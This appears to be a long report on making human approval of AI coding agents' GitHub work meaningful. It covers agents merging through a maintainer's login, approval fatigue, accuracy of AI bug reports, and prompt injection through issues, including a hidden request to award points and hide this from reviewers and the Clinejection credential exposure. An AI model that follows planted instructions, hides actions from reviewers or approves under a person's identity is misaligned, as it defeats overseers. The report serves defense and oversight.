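The problem of identity carries over completely, since an agent using a maintainer's login can add `~fix` to an issue as easily as it can approve a pull request. A label is also weaker evidence than an approval in other respects:

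| Question | Approval of a pull request | Trigger label on an issue |
|---|---|---|
| Which account acted? | GitHub records it | GitHub records it |
| Which version did it apply to? | GitHub records the exact commit | GitHub doesn't record it |
| Can authors approve their own work? | No, if the project requires someone else's approval | Yes, if they have triage access |
| What if the content changes later? | GitHub can cancel the approval on a protected branch | The label stays |
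| Did a person decide? | GitHub doesn't record it | GitHub doesn't record it |

In under three weeks at Bashi AI, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals on 84 pull requests because the code had changed since the review. Issues probably change less often than code under review, but a label would have stayed in place through all of those changes.

An approval can also take effect before its conditions are met. One of the engineers approved two pull requests "with one precondition", but GitHub counted these as ordinary approvals, and both pull requests merged through Manji's account before anyone had met the precondition. If a maintainer adds `~fix` and comments that the work should wait until after the next release, a workflow triggered by the label will still start immediately. The maintainer should wait until after the release to add the label.

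A project could audit its labels much as Manji audited merges. For each run of the coding agent, it would check that an account other than the one that filed the issue had added the trigger label before the run, and that the issue's text hadn't changed between the labeling and the run. Checking the text would require the stored hash described earlier. The audit could find missing and outdated approvals, but it couldn't show that a person had made the decision.

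People may look less closely at an issue than at a pull request. Adding a label takes one click, and a maintainer may feel safe approving a doubtful report because someone will review the code later. That reviewer may assume the maintainer has confirmed the bug.

### What large studies of pull requests show

In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) looked for signs of human decisions in a much larger collection of pull requests. They classified 29,585 from five AI coding tools by who started the work and who merged it. Agents started at least 96% of the pull requests made with Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while people started more than 95% of those made with OpenAI's tools and Claude Code.

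People also appeared to control almost all merges. Accounts classified as agents merged only 54 of the pull requests, or 0.24% of those merged. A person had reviewed 33 of these before a bot merged them. The other 21 had no recorded review, but people may have set up automatic merging for them in advance.

These figures are limited evidence that a person decided, because Chung and Hassan treated the account that performed the merge as the approver and classified accounts by their type and name. Their method would count the merges that agents made through Manji's account as human decisions.

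The same limitation may affect the figures for who started the work. The pull requests come from AIDev, a collection introduced by Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. They identified Devin's pull requests by its own account, OpenAI Codex's by the branch name and Claude Code's by a co-author line. If Codex and Claude Code often commit through a user's account, much of the work that appears to have started with people may have started with agents. Chung and Hassan instead attribute the contrast mainly to different ways of working with the tools.

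They also warn that their data can't distinguish a thorough review from someone typing "looks good to me" after 30 seconds.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from the same collection. About 61% had no recorded review, and agents alone had reviewed another 23%. People had visibly taken part in the remaining 16%, a figure that counts brief remarks and commands as participation. Of the comments people wrote, 28% were instructions to an agent.

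Maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, so people probably looked at a larger share than the records show. Pull requests written by people often lack visible review too. In repositories that had pull requests from both people and agents, Duma and colleagues found human participation in about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. Both studies rely mostly on data from 2025, and they share a source, so they don't independently confirm each other.

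Other evidence suggests that people who do review agents' code may take more care with it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most respondents reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones. But the extra rounds could also mean that the code had more problems, and people who report less trust don't always review more cautiously.

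### Approval fatigue

Coding agents also ask for approval while they work, for example before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many requests in a row stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

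Anthropic ran a more informative experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the decline over a session should concern any project that asks a maintainer to approve dozens of issues each morning.

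Smaller studies support the same conclusion. Only 3 of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reported reading permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request hadn't made clear what the command would do.

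Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. An issue is more like a plan than a command, because it describes work that a person may or may not want, so maintainers might read issues more carefully than permission requests. But people may reject plans more often simply because plans contain more to disagree with.

An approver's decision also depends on what they see. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 actions proposed by an agent. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. For instance, sending a file to an approved recipient could look harmless even though the agent had built the file from data the user had said not to share.

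| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

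Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The equivalent for a bug report would be to show the approver its evidence, origin and scope. Reading these would take longer than reading a title, and people in the study still approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions under the best conditions.

Fatigue also makes past approvals a poor guide to what a project can exempt from approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If a maintainer has approved fifty reports from the same bug finder, the project should find out how many of them the maintainer checked. It should do this before it lets agents start work on the next fifty without approval.

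### Approvals that agents give in their own name

An agent no longer needs to use a person's account to give an approval that counts. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that administrators could let Copilot's approval count towards the number of approvals a repository requires. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can control it for an enterprise, an organization or a single repository, and can limit the file paths that Copilot may approve. If someone adds commits after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval, as it would a person's.

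Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment counts as an approval only if an administrator has turned that feature on.

A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had announced that Copilot could automatically review pull requests written by bots, including those from its own coding agent. With both features on, Copilot might write a change and also approve it for merging. The approval announcement lists no exception for Copilot's own work, so a project should test whether Copilot can approve its own changes before enabling the approval feature.

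The coding agent may also be able to influence the review. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch under review, so a pull request can change the instructions Copilot uses to judge it. Administrators should exclude instruction files from the paths Copilot may approve, so that a person has to look at any pull request that changes them.

GitHub records Copilot's approvals under Copilot's name, so an auditor who reads the names can tell them apart from a person's approvals, which was impossible at Bashi AI. But a rule that only counts approvals makes no distinction between the two.

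Some teams deliberately divide the work between people and AI. Claude writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, while human engineers own the final approval, according to Clinton in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. The software developer Simon Willison reports that the team behind Claude Code still reviews critical changes manually but increasingly relies on automated review for the product's "outer layers". A project could divide agent-filed issues in the same way, for example by letting an agent approve documentation fixes while a person approves any change to the login code.

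### Making an approval mean that a person decided

Manji recommends giving each agent its own identity, so that the record at least separates agents from people. Workflows that use GitHub's default token already have their own identity. Agents on a developer's computer are harder to distinguish from the developer, because they often use the developer's login, as they did at Bashi AI. Some sessions there added their names to the work and others didn't, so a project shouldn't rely on agents to identify themselves.

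Separate identities aren't enough, because on GitHub the permission that lets an agent open a pull request also lets it submit a review. The project also has to decide whose approval counts. Manji suggests a code-owners file, which lists who is responsible for each part of the code, and a rule that one of those owners must approve changes to it. If the file lists only people, agents can still comment and approve, but their approvals don't satisfy the rule. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a similar rule that requires particular teams to approve changes to sensitive files.

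Projects should also check an older setting that controls whether automated workflows can give approvals that count. GitHub (2022) let administrators block these approvals, but left them allowed by default to avoid breaking existing workflows.

The equivalent for trigger labels is an actor rule that lists only people. Only people should be able to change that rule, since an agent that can edit the list can add itself.

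All of these rules fail if an agent can log in as one of the approvers, so the decision has to come through a channel that no agent can use. Manji points out that when an agent records that the maintainer agreed, its note isn't independent evidence. A maintainer could approve issues from a separate account, on a phone that no agent can control. Approving on the computer where an agent runs would be less secure if the agent can operate the maintainer's browser.

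An agent can still prepare the decision. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets Claude Code run without interruption when it writes code but switches to interactive mode when it reviews pull requests for him. He checks each review before it goes out. A maintainer could have an agent investigate a bug report in the same way, then add the trigger label personally.

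A project should also define what an approval means. A trigger label could mean that the maintainer reproduced the bug, or only that the report looks plausible and the work is worth paying for. Both of Bashi AI's engineers said that review mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the code they were reviewing, such as real data. By that standard, a maintainer who tries to reproduce a bug adds more than one who only reads the report closely.

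These remedies are mostly untested. Three days after the study period ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using Manji's account, although Manji planned to give them their own identity before the audit.

None of them makes a person pay attention, but a project can measure whether people do. After telling its maintainers about the test, it could occasionally file bug reports it knows are false and count how often someone approves one. The program that starts the coding agent would have to skip these reports.

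## How often agents' bug reports and fixes are right

Planting false bug reports shows how many of them a maintainer lets through. How much those misses matter depends on how many false reports agents themselves file, and so does the amount of review work that a gate before execution saves.

### What maintainers decided about bugs that AI found

The largest direct count comes from Liu and colleagues, whose collection includes 396 reports of bugs found by an AI system. Maintainers confirmed 101, rejected 48 and reached no clear verdict on the other 247.

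Maintainers confirmed about a quarter of all AI-found reports, and 68% of those they decided. The rate among decided reports with no known AI involvement was 51%, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because AI-found bugs are spread unevenly across projects and were mostly reported in 2026. When Liu and colleagues compared decided reports from the same project and calendar quarter, the share confirmed was 3.7 points lower for AI-found reports than for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

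Many of the undecided reports got no answer. Maintainers replied to fewer than a fifth of AI-found reports within 30 days. Of the 160 that closed within 90 days, 71 closed with no verdict and no follow-up comment. Maintainers may have settled the clearest cases first, so the undecided reports could be better or worse than the decided ones. A coding agent that starts on every open issue would act on all of these reports.

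When maintainers rejected AI-found reports, they cited incorrect claims more often than when they rejected other reports. In one case, a security company used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to examine Browser-use, a tool that lets AI systems operate a web browser. The resulting report described an attack that required control of a particular web address, but that address was a constant written into the code.

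The evidence attached to a report can be wrong too. Maintainers rejected 24% (8 of 34) of the reproducers, which are scripts or steps meant to trigger the bug, that reporters said they had generated with AI, compared with 5% of other reproducers. But reports had about twice the odds of being confirmed when the reporter had used AI to reproduce or test the bug. Using AI to write the report made no clear difference to those odds.

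Liu and colleagues also filed 53 reports of bugs that AI had found by fuzzing, or feeding a program unusual inputs until it fails. Before filing, people reran each reproducer on the latest version and checked that the test used the software as its documentation intends. Maintainers confirmed 37 and rejected 2. The human checks and the fuzzing probably both helped, since fuzzing bases each report on an actual failure.

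Accuracy also seems to be improving. The valid share of decided reports with any AI involvement rose by about five percentage points per quarter. Liu and colleagues cite a still higher figure from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which 1,587 (91%) of the 1,752 assessed security findings initially rated high or critical were valid.

### The record at curl

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, ended its bug bounty early in 2026, after the share of security reports they could confirm had fallen below 5%. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), the share was back to 15 or 16% by April, about where it had been before AI reports became common. Reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, asked other projects whether they saw the same trend, and people from more than two dozen, including the Linux kernel,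 Firefox and Python, said yes.

A report that isn't a vulnerability can still describe a real bug, so a share of 15% doesn't mean that the other 85% were false. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that an Anthropic scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email in November 2026. The maintainers accepted 5 as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong. So 11% of the reports described vulnerabilities, and 91% described a bug of some kind.

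An earlier review had a similar result. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* that a security engineer, presumably using OpenAI's models, had listed 22 issues in curl. The project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

A false bug report can do more damage than wasting time. The completely wrong finding described correct code in curl as unsafe and recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. A coding agent that acted on this detailed report without a check could have made curl less secure.

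Stenberg now complains mostly that the reports are far too long and often describe problems that no user has ever run into. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. He was considering whether curl should stay in the scanning program if the findings remained so trivial.

### Real bugs that nobody would have fixed

Curl's experience matches a larger experiment. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 20 software projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and identified 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then had ten AI models search the old code for bugs.

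The best run found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched one of those bugs.

Most of those findings were still real bugs. Paina and colleagues gave a sample of findings from nine of the models to a panel of AI judges, which had to demonstrate each bug on the actual code. The panel confirmed 84% of the findings that matched no maintainer's fix. A person who graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts agreed with it on 93% of the cases that both could decide. For three of the models, 64 to 73% of findings were valid, compared with 89 to 95% for the others.

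Agents and maintainers tend to find different kinds of bugs. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Maintainers more often added code for a type of input the software was supposed to support but didn't.

Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers, at their current pace, would fix only 21 to 27% of the agents' findings within ten years. A readiness check that reproduces bugs would still pass many of the findings left unfixed, so a person would have to choose which are worth a pull request. However, the estimate assumes that fixing a bug takes as much human effort as it does now. If agents reduce that effort, some bugs that maintainers would have ignored may become worth fixing.

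### Merge rates for GitHub's own agents

GitHub has published how often maintainers merged pull requests that began with an agent's finding. By its count, they merged 76 of the 96 pull requests (79%) that came from the duplicate-code detector, which assigns its issues straight to Copilot. They merged 26 of 33 (79%) for Large File Simplifier, which files issues about oversized files for other agents to split up, and 58 of 74 (78%) for Go Module Usage Expert, whose findings often become tasks after a person calls in the planning agent.

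Leaving out the person apparently did not lower these merge rates. The duplicate-code detector had a higher rate than Plan Command (67%, according to GitHub), which a developer starts. But a reviewer can confirm that a file is too long or that two functions are alike by looking at them. Bug reports are harder to judge, and CI Doctor, the closest example among GitHub's agents, has only 13 pull requests.

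Merge rates also vary with how people use an agent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) found that 77% of agents' pull requests in popular Python projects had been merged, but the rate was 90% for OpenAI Codex and 38% for Devin.

### Fixes that need another fix

A merged change can still be wrong. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (*Who Finishes the Job?*, 2026) searched for later changes that corrected 6,774 merged pull requests from five coding agents. The candidates were bug fixes that were merged into the same repository within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. An AI model then judged whether each one repaired something the earlier pull request had introduced. When a person checked a sample, 90% of the repairs the model had identified were genuine.

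Of the 4,505 agent pull requests with a full 30 days of follow-up, 4.5% needed a verified fix. To compare agents with people, the researchers used a shorter period that their data covered for both:

| Who wrote the merged change | Merged pull requests | Followed by a verified fix |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 2,012 | 3.68% |
| People | 4,063 | 2.34% |

Within the same repositories, the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, which needed about 13 more fixes per thousand changes. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.10 to 2.39, so the true gap could be slight or quite large.

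The agent that did the original work opened 69.6% of the 263 verified fixes to agents' work, and people opened 27.4%. Agents can evidently write many of their own repairs, but this doesn't show that they notice their own mistakes, because a person may have found the problem and told the agent to fix it. It also doesn't show that agents repair 70% of their mistakes, since the study counts only those that somebody fixed within a month.

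The study provides even less evidence about bug reports, because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues didn't examine whether an agent had filed the issue behind each pull request or whether the original bug was real. If an agent "fixes" a nonexistent bug by adding a harmless check, nobody has a reason to correct the change later, so it counts as a success.

It isn't settled whether agents' changes are worse than people's. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people and found that the agents' changes introduced bugs about as often or less often. They studied only Python projects and traced bugs to the commits that caused them, instead of looking for follow-up fixes. Both teams used pull requests from 2025, and newer models may do better.

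### When one mistake passes every check

If the same model files a bug report, writes the fix and reviews it, the three steps may provide only one chance to catch an error. An agent built on the model that misread curl's code might accept the report because it misreads the code in the same way, then write the harmful patch and approve it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a fixing agent and a reviewing agent each fail to recognize 30% of false reports. If their mistakes are independent, 9% of false reports get past both, rising to 30% if they always miss the same ones.

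Paina and colleagues measured part of this effect. Within the same type of bug, the bugs found in repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. Different models also found many of the same bugs. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a known bug that all nine Luna runs had found, but a 5% chance of finding one that they had all missed. A second company's model may therefore be a less independent checker than a project expects. But these figures describe bugs that models overlook together, and models may not share false beliefs to the same degree.

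An audit in the same study is closer to a model checking its own reports. GPT-5.6 Terra had written the descriptions of the bugs that maintainers fixed, and the researchers later had it check them for errors. In a sample of 100 descriptions, a person rejected 12 and the model rejected 17, but they agreed on only 6 of the rejections. If the person was right, the model missed half of the faulty descriptions and rejected 11 that were fine. The researchers didn't try a different model as the auditor, so some of the errors may have been hard for any model to spot.

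Tests submitted with a fix can fail to show that it works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that agents wrote to make software faster and that maintainers merged. For most of them, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the change had achieved anything. Nine changes brought no significant improvement or made the software slower on its main workload, and 14 altered its behavior in ways the description didn't mention.

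None of these studies follows a false report through all three steps with the same model, so the size of the combined effect is unknown. The best protection is evidence from outside the model, such as a failure a user experienced or documentation of what the code should do.

### When triage saves time

A project can estimate whether checking reports before execution, known as triage, would save its reviewers time. The estimate needs four quantities:

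- *t*, the time to triage one report
- *p*, the share of reports that are right
- *c*, the share of wrong reports that triage catches
- *T*, the time to review a needless pull request

Without triage, a share 1 − *p* of reports leads to needless pull requests, so the average waste is (1 − *p*)*T* per report. Triage removes a share *c* of that waste but adds *t* to every report. It therefore saves time when:

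*t* < *c*(1 − *p*)*T*

Suppose triage takes 5 minutes and catches 70% of wrong reports, and reviewing a needless pull request takes 30 minutes. These three numbers are invented. The values of *p* below come from the evidence above, and each is based on a different definition of a correct report.

| What counts as right | *p* | Longest triage time that pays off | Effect of 5-minute triage on 100 reports |
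|---|---|---|---|
| The report describes some real problem (curl's 45 findings) | 0.91 | 1.9 minutes | Costs 5.2 hours |
| Maintainers confirmed it, among those they decided (Liu and colleagues) | 0.68 | 6.7 minutes | Saves 2.9 hours |
| Maintainers would fix it within ten years (Paina and colleagues) | 0.25 | 15.8 minutes | Saves 17.9 hours |

With these times, triage saves time if fewer than about 76% of reports are right. A project that wants every real bug fixed might do better without triage, but one that wants only the important bugs fixed would save a lot of time with it.

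The formula leaves out several things. Triage sometimes turns away good reports, as the model did with 11 descriptions in the audit. Running a coding agent costs money, and a wrong report can cause harm during the run or after a bad change merges. A fuller version would be:

*t* + *fpV* < *c*(1 − *p*)(*T* + *R* + *H*)

Here *f* is the share of correct reports that triage rejects, *V* is the net value of fixing one of those bugs, *R* is the cost of a run, and *H* is the expected harm from acting on a wrong report. *V*, *R* and *H* are in the same unit. If *H* is large, triage can be worthwhile even when nearly all reports are correct.

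Each report may also take longer than five minutes. In Liu and colleagues' data, the median AI-found report was about 2,850 characters long, against about 1,640 for reports with no known AI involvement. Willison (2026), in *26th May 2026*, quotes Stenberg as saying that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, typically "very detailed and long". But time spent on a good report is partly recovered, because someone who already understands the bug can review the fix faster.

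The formula assumes that a project has time to review every useful fix. At curl, 11 of the bugs from the November scan were still waiting when Stenberg wrote about them. With a backlog like that, maintainers also have to use triage to decide which real bugs to handle first.

### How open-source projects have responded

Many projects try to make contributors screen their own AI-generated work. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) classified 281 policies on AI contributions, mostly from popular projects on GitHub. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions, but 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the work before submitting it.

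Only 31.3% of the policies cover issues, bugs or security reports. Of all the policies, 15.7% permit AI use for these and 14.6% forbid it.

Outright bans on autonomous agents are uncommon. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against low-quality AI contributions, and 26 (13.8%) were such bans, so at most about 9% of the 281 policies contain one. Projects more often threaten to close bad pull requests or block the people who send them.

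Some rules apply when an issue is filed. The policy of rust-analyzer, a tool for Rust programmers, bars autonomous agents from opening issues as well as pull requests. Vitest, a testing tool, labels fully automated issues "maybe automated" and closes them after three days unless a person responds. This takes maintainers little effort and checks whether anyone will vouch for the report, but not whether the report is true. The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, directly instructs autonomous agents not to contribute, which works only if they read and obey it.

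Since 26 October 2026, the curl project has asked people to file less serious vulnerabilities in its public tracker, where anyone can help assess them. Each suspected vulnerability first gets the label `vuln:ASSESS`, which stays until the maintainers reach a verdict. A coding agent could wait to act on a report while it has that label.

Most of these policies are aimed at outside contributors. A project's own bug finder could file unchecked reports every night without breaking them.

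## What can go wrong before anyone reviews the code

If such a bug finder's reports go straight to a coding agent, at least two agents have run before a reviewer sees a pull request. One may have followed an instruction that a stranger planted, or the two may have kept creating work for each other for days. Reviewing only the finished change is enough if nothing like this happens first, or if the project can limit the damage.

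### How a stranger's text becomes an internal report

Suppose an outsider comments that an app crashes when it opens a large file, and adds that the fix should also turn off a security check. A triage agent reads the comment and files an issue that lists turning off the check as part of the fix. The coding agent then receives a report from the project's own bot, with the usual headings and labels and nothing to show that an outsider added that requirement.

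The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses "provenance loss" for losing the record of where a piece of text came from, and "safety attribute laundering" for when the text then seems to have more authority than its origin justifies. This can happen without an attacker, because an agent's summary can easily turn a user's "I think the cache causes this" into "the cache causes this". *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) examines whether ordinary handoffs between agents preserve the warning that a claim is unverified.

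Indirect evidence suggests that the second agent would trust the new issue more than the original comment. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same unsafe instruction in different files of a coding project. An agent running GPT-5.4 followed it 2.6 times as often in a README or to-do file as in a code or data file. An issue that lists work to do is more like a to-do file than a code file, though the size of the effect may differ in an issue tracker. Across all the paper's tests, agents that didn't follow an instruction mostly ignored it without objecting, so a failed attack may give maintainers no warning.

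An agent may also be more likely to act on a request when it comes from another agent. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) found that every model tested carried out a harmful command when another agent asked for it, but newer models have since replaced those.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested laundering more directly, using the long-term memory of an agent that gave less weight to information from untrusted sources. The attack succeeded every time when hostile text arrived through a tool the agent trusted, and never when the text kept the low rating of its original source. But low ratings made the agent discount true corrections from untrusted sources, and its accuracy on contradictory information fell from 100% to 54% on average. A tracker that applied the same rule would presumably neglect some accurate reports from newcomers.

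According to GitHub's specification, the memory that agents share between runs has a separate branch for each trust level, and only runs at that level can write to it. Under integrity filtering, however, an issue's trust level depends mainly on who filed it. A project could close this gap by giving each agent-filed issue the lowest trust level of anything the agent had read. The job that files the issue should determine that level from the logs, since an agent that has followed a hostile instruction can't be relied on to report it.

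Another option is to keep the issue away from the agent that writes the code. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent reads the issue and can pass a hint to a second agent, which writes the fix without seeing the issue. The protection depends on how much the hint can contain, because a hint as long as a bug report could also include the hostile instruction.

### How often people attack agents through issues

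*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that agents receive but GitHub doesn't display to people. It found 43 attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items. The true number is higher, because the search didn't count attacks in visible text. More than half of the 43 targeted a specific agent that the project runs, usually one that sorts new issues.

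One of these attacks used an issue filed by Kings_Herald, a small game bot on the chat platform Discord. Players suggest features, the bot files their suggestions as GitHub issues, and the owner has a coding agent implement them. In September 2026 a player asked for a new command, and the issue contained a hidden request to award that player a million points and conceal this from reviewers. The stakes were trivial, but a company that turns customers' messages into issues for a coding agent has the same arrangement.

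Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text from outsiders but keeping hidden text from a project's own members and bots. That rule would have let the Kings_Herald request through, because the project's own bot had filed it. Removing all hidden text would have removed the request, unless a filing agent had restated it in visible words.

Hidden text also weakens human approval. A maintainer who approves an issue after reading it on GitHub's website hasn't seen everything the coding agent will receive, so the approval page would have to show the raw text. Closing a suspicious issue isn't enough, because an agent that searches old issues for duplicates can still read it. In November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged.

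Some projects use hidden text to coordinate their own agents. Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden notes in 10 projects that recorded an approval, marked a change as ready to merge or recorded a bypassed check. Anyone who can comment could type the same note, and it would work if the program that reads it doesn't check the author. Nakibly and Babo saw no attacker try this, but they advise projects to record permission with something visible that only maintainers can set, such as a label.

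### Two incidents

On 21 December 2025, Cline, an AI coding tool with about five million installs, added an agent to respond to new GitHub issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher adnanthekhan found that a hostile issue could have exposed the credentials Cline used to publish its software, which an attacker could then have used to send malicious updates to Cline's users.

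The researcher, adnanthekhan, reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no substantive reply to several messages, and published the findings on 9 February. Cline then removed its AI workflows for issues and pull requests, tightened its release jobs and replaced its credentials. But it deleted the wrong publishing token, and on 17 February someone used the exposed one to release an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed an unrelated program. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. The researcher considers the issue agent the most obvious way the attacker could have got the token but couldn't confirm it.

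The flaw could have exposed these credentials even if no coding agent had started and no one had opened a pull request. Requiring a person to approve every coding task wouldn't have prevented this, because a triage agent reads new issues before anyone approves them.

Agents from large AI companies have had similar flaws. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, the researcher Aonan Guan found that text in pull requests and issues could misdirect these agents. Anthropic's security-review agent could be made to reveal GitHub access tokens and the API key for Anthropic's models. The companies paid Guan for the reports.

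### How reports and fixes can feed each other

If every report starts a coding agent, the length of a loop depends on *r*, the average number of new reports each fix causes. If *r* is below 1, one report leads to an average of 1/(1 − *r*) fixes, which is two if *r* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the expected number of fixes has no limit. A bug finder may also take a long time to run out of bugs to report, since agents can find many real ones that maintainers would never get round to fixing.

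Ordinary automation can loop in the same way. In May 2026 a developer opened a release pull request and found 119 commits in a row that only raised the version number. The release workflow ran on every push to a particular branch. It raised the version number each time but discarded the new number if a release was already waiting. Someone noticed that the waiting release showed an old version. To fix this, they made the workflow push the new number to the branch. Each push then started another run, and the loop continued for three weeks.

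GitHub's default token would have prevented the loop, but the workflow used a GitHub App's token. The developer ended the loop by making the release job skip any run that its own bot had started. The change that caused the loop looked like a sensible bug fix, so a reviewer would have had to trace the whole sequence of events to spot the problem.

A faster loop occurred in January 2026 in Google's repository for Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent. The project's bot repeatedly added and removed the label `status/need-triage` on one issue, leaving more than 4,600 entries. Commenters in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage traced this to two scripted jobs. One added the label, and the other removed it because it didn't recognize that the first had permission. Probably no AI model was involved, but if this had been a trigger label, each addition could have started a coding agent.

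Loops also exist inside agents. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned 6,549 projects for code that could keep calling a model or a tool with no reliable limit. They confirmed 68 such flaws in 47 projects. In one, the program calls the model again with a longer history each time the model requests a web search, and stops only when the model makes no further search requests.

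Most agent frameworks can limit repeated steps, but Hou and colleagues note that developers may leave the limit out or put it where it doesn't cover the loop. A loop between bug reports and fixes is harder to limit because it runs through several programs. Each agent can finish its own task within its limits while the loop continues.

The closest documented case with agents is probably the flood of duplicate issues at CleverAgents, but that was repeated filing, not a full cycle of reports and fixes.

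### Limits that bound a loop

GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* gives the example of a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more. After five rounds, it would have started 363 agents. A run can therefore assign only one agent by default. This stops the number from multiplying, but a chain of single runs can still go on indefinitely, as the release workflow did.

Projects need several limits, because each one misses something:

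| Limit | What it bounds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Issues per run (one by default) | A sudden burst of reports | An hourly workflow, which can file 168 issues a week |
| Duplicate removal | Reports with nearly identical titles | The same bug described in different words |
| Expiry | Reports that nobody takes up | Issues that an agent has already started on |
| Time per run (20 minutes by default for the agent) | A run that never finishes | A long series of short runs |
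| Runs per user, such as five an hour | An outsider who keeps starting an agent | Anyone with write access, whom GitHub exempts by default |
| Daily spending | Total AI use, whatever the cause | The cost of running tests |
| Length of a chain | Reports that lead to more reports | A report with no recorded connection to an earlier one |

An agent that uses a maintainer's token also gets the exemption for people with write access. Administrators can remove this exemption. They should also explicitly set the limit on starting other workflows, because GitHub gives different defaults, one and three, on two of its pages.

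Duplicate removal counts how many single-character changes would turn one issue title into another. If a project allows a difference of one character, "Crash on page 3" and "Crash on page 8" count as duplicates, although they may be separate bugs. The check would not match "Export drops last row" with "Final row missing from exported table", which could describe the same bug. According to GitHub, the check covers open issues and those closed in the past 30 days. If a report expires but the bug remains, the bug finder can report it again a month later.

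GitHub also has a setting that closes a workflow's older issues whenever the workflow files a new one. This suits weekly status reports, but in a bug finder it would close reports of bugs that nobody had fixed.

A daily spending limit is the best protection against a loop that nobody foresaw, because it works regardless of what caused the loop. Agentic Workflows have one, which prevents agents from starting once spending reaches it. But a loop early on Saturday could use up the day's allowance and leave new reports from users unsorted.

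GitHub's guide lists no limit on the length of a chain of agent-filed issues, so a project would have to build its own. It could give every issue a depth, starting at zero for those that a person filed or approved. If an agent filed a new issue while working on an existing one, the new issue's depth would be one higher. The program that starts the coding agent could then refuse any issue with a depth above two until a person approved it. The job that files the issue should set the depth, so that the agent can't change it.

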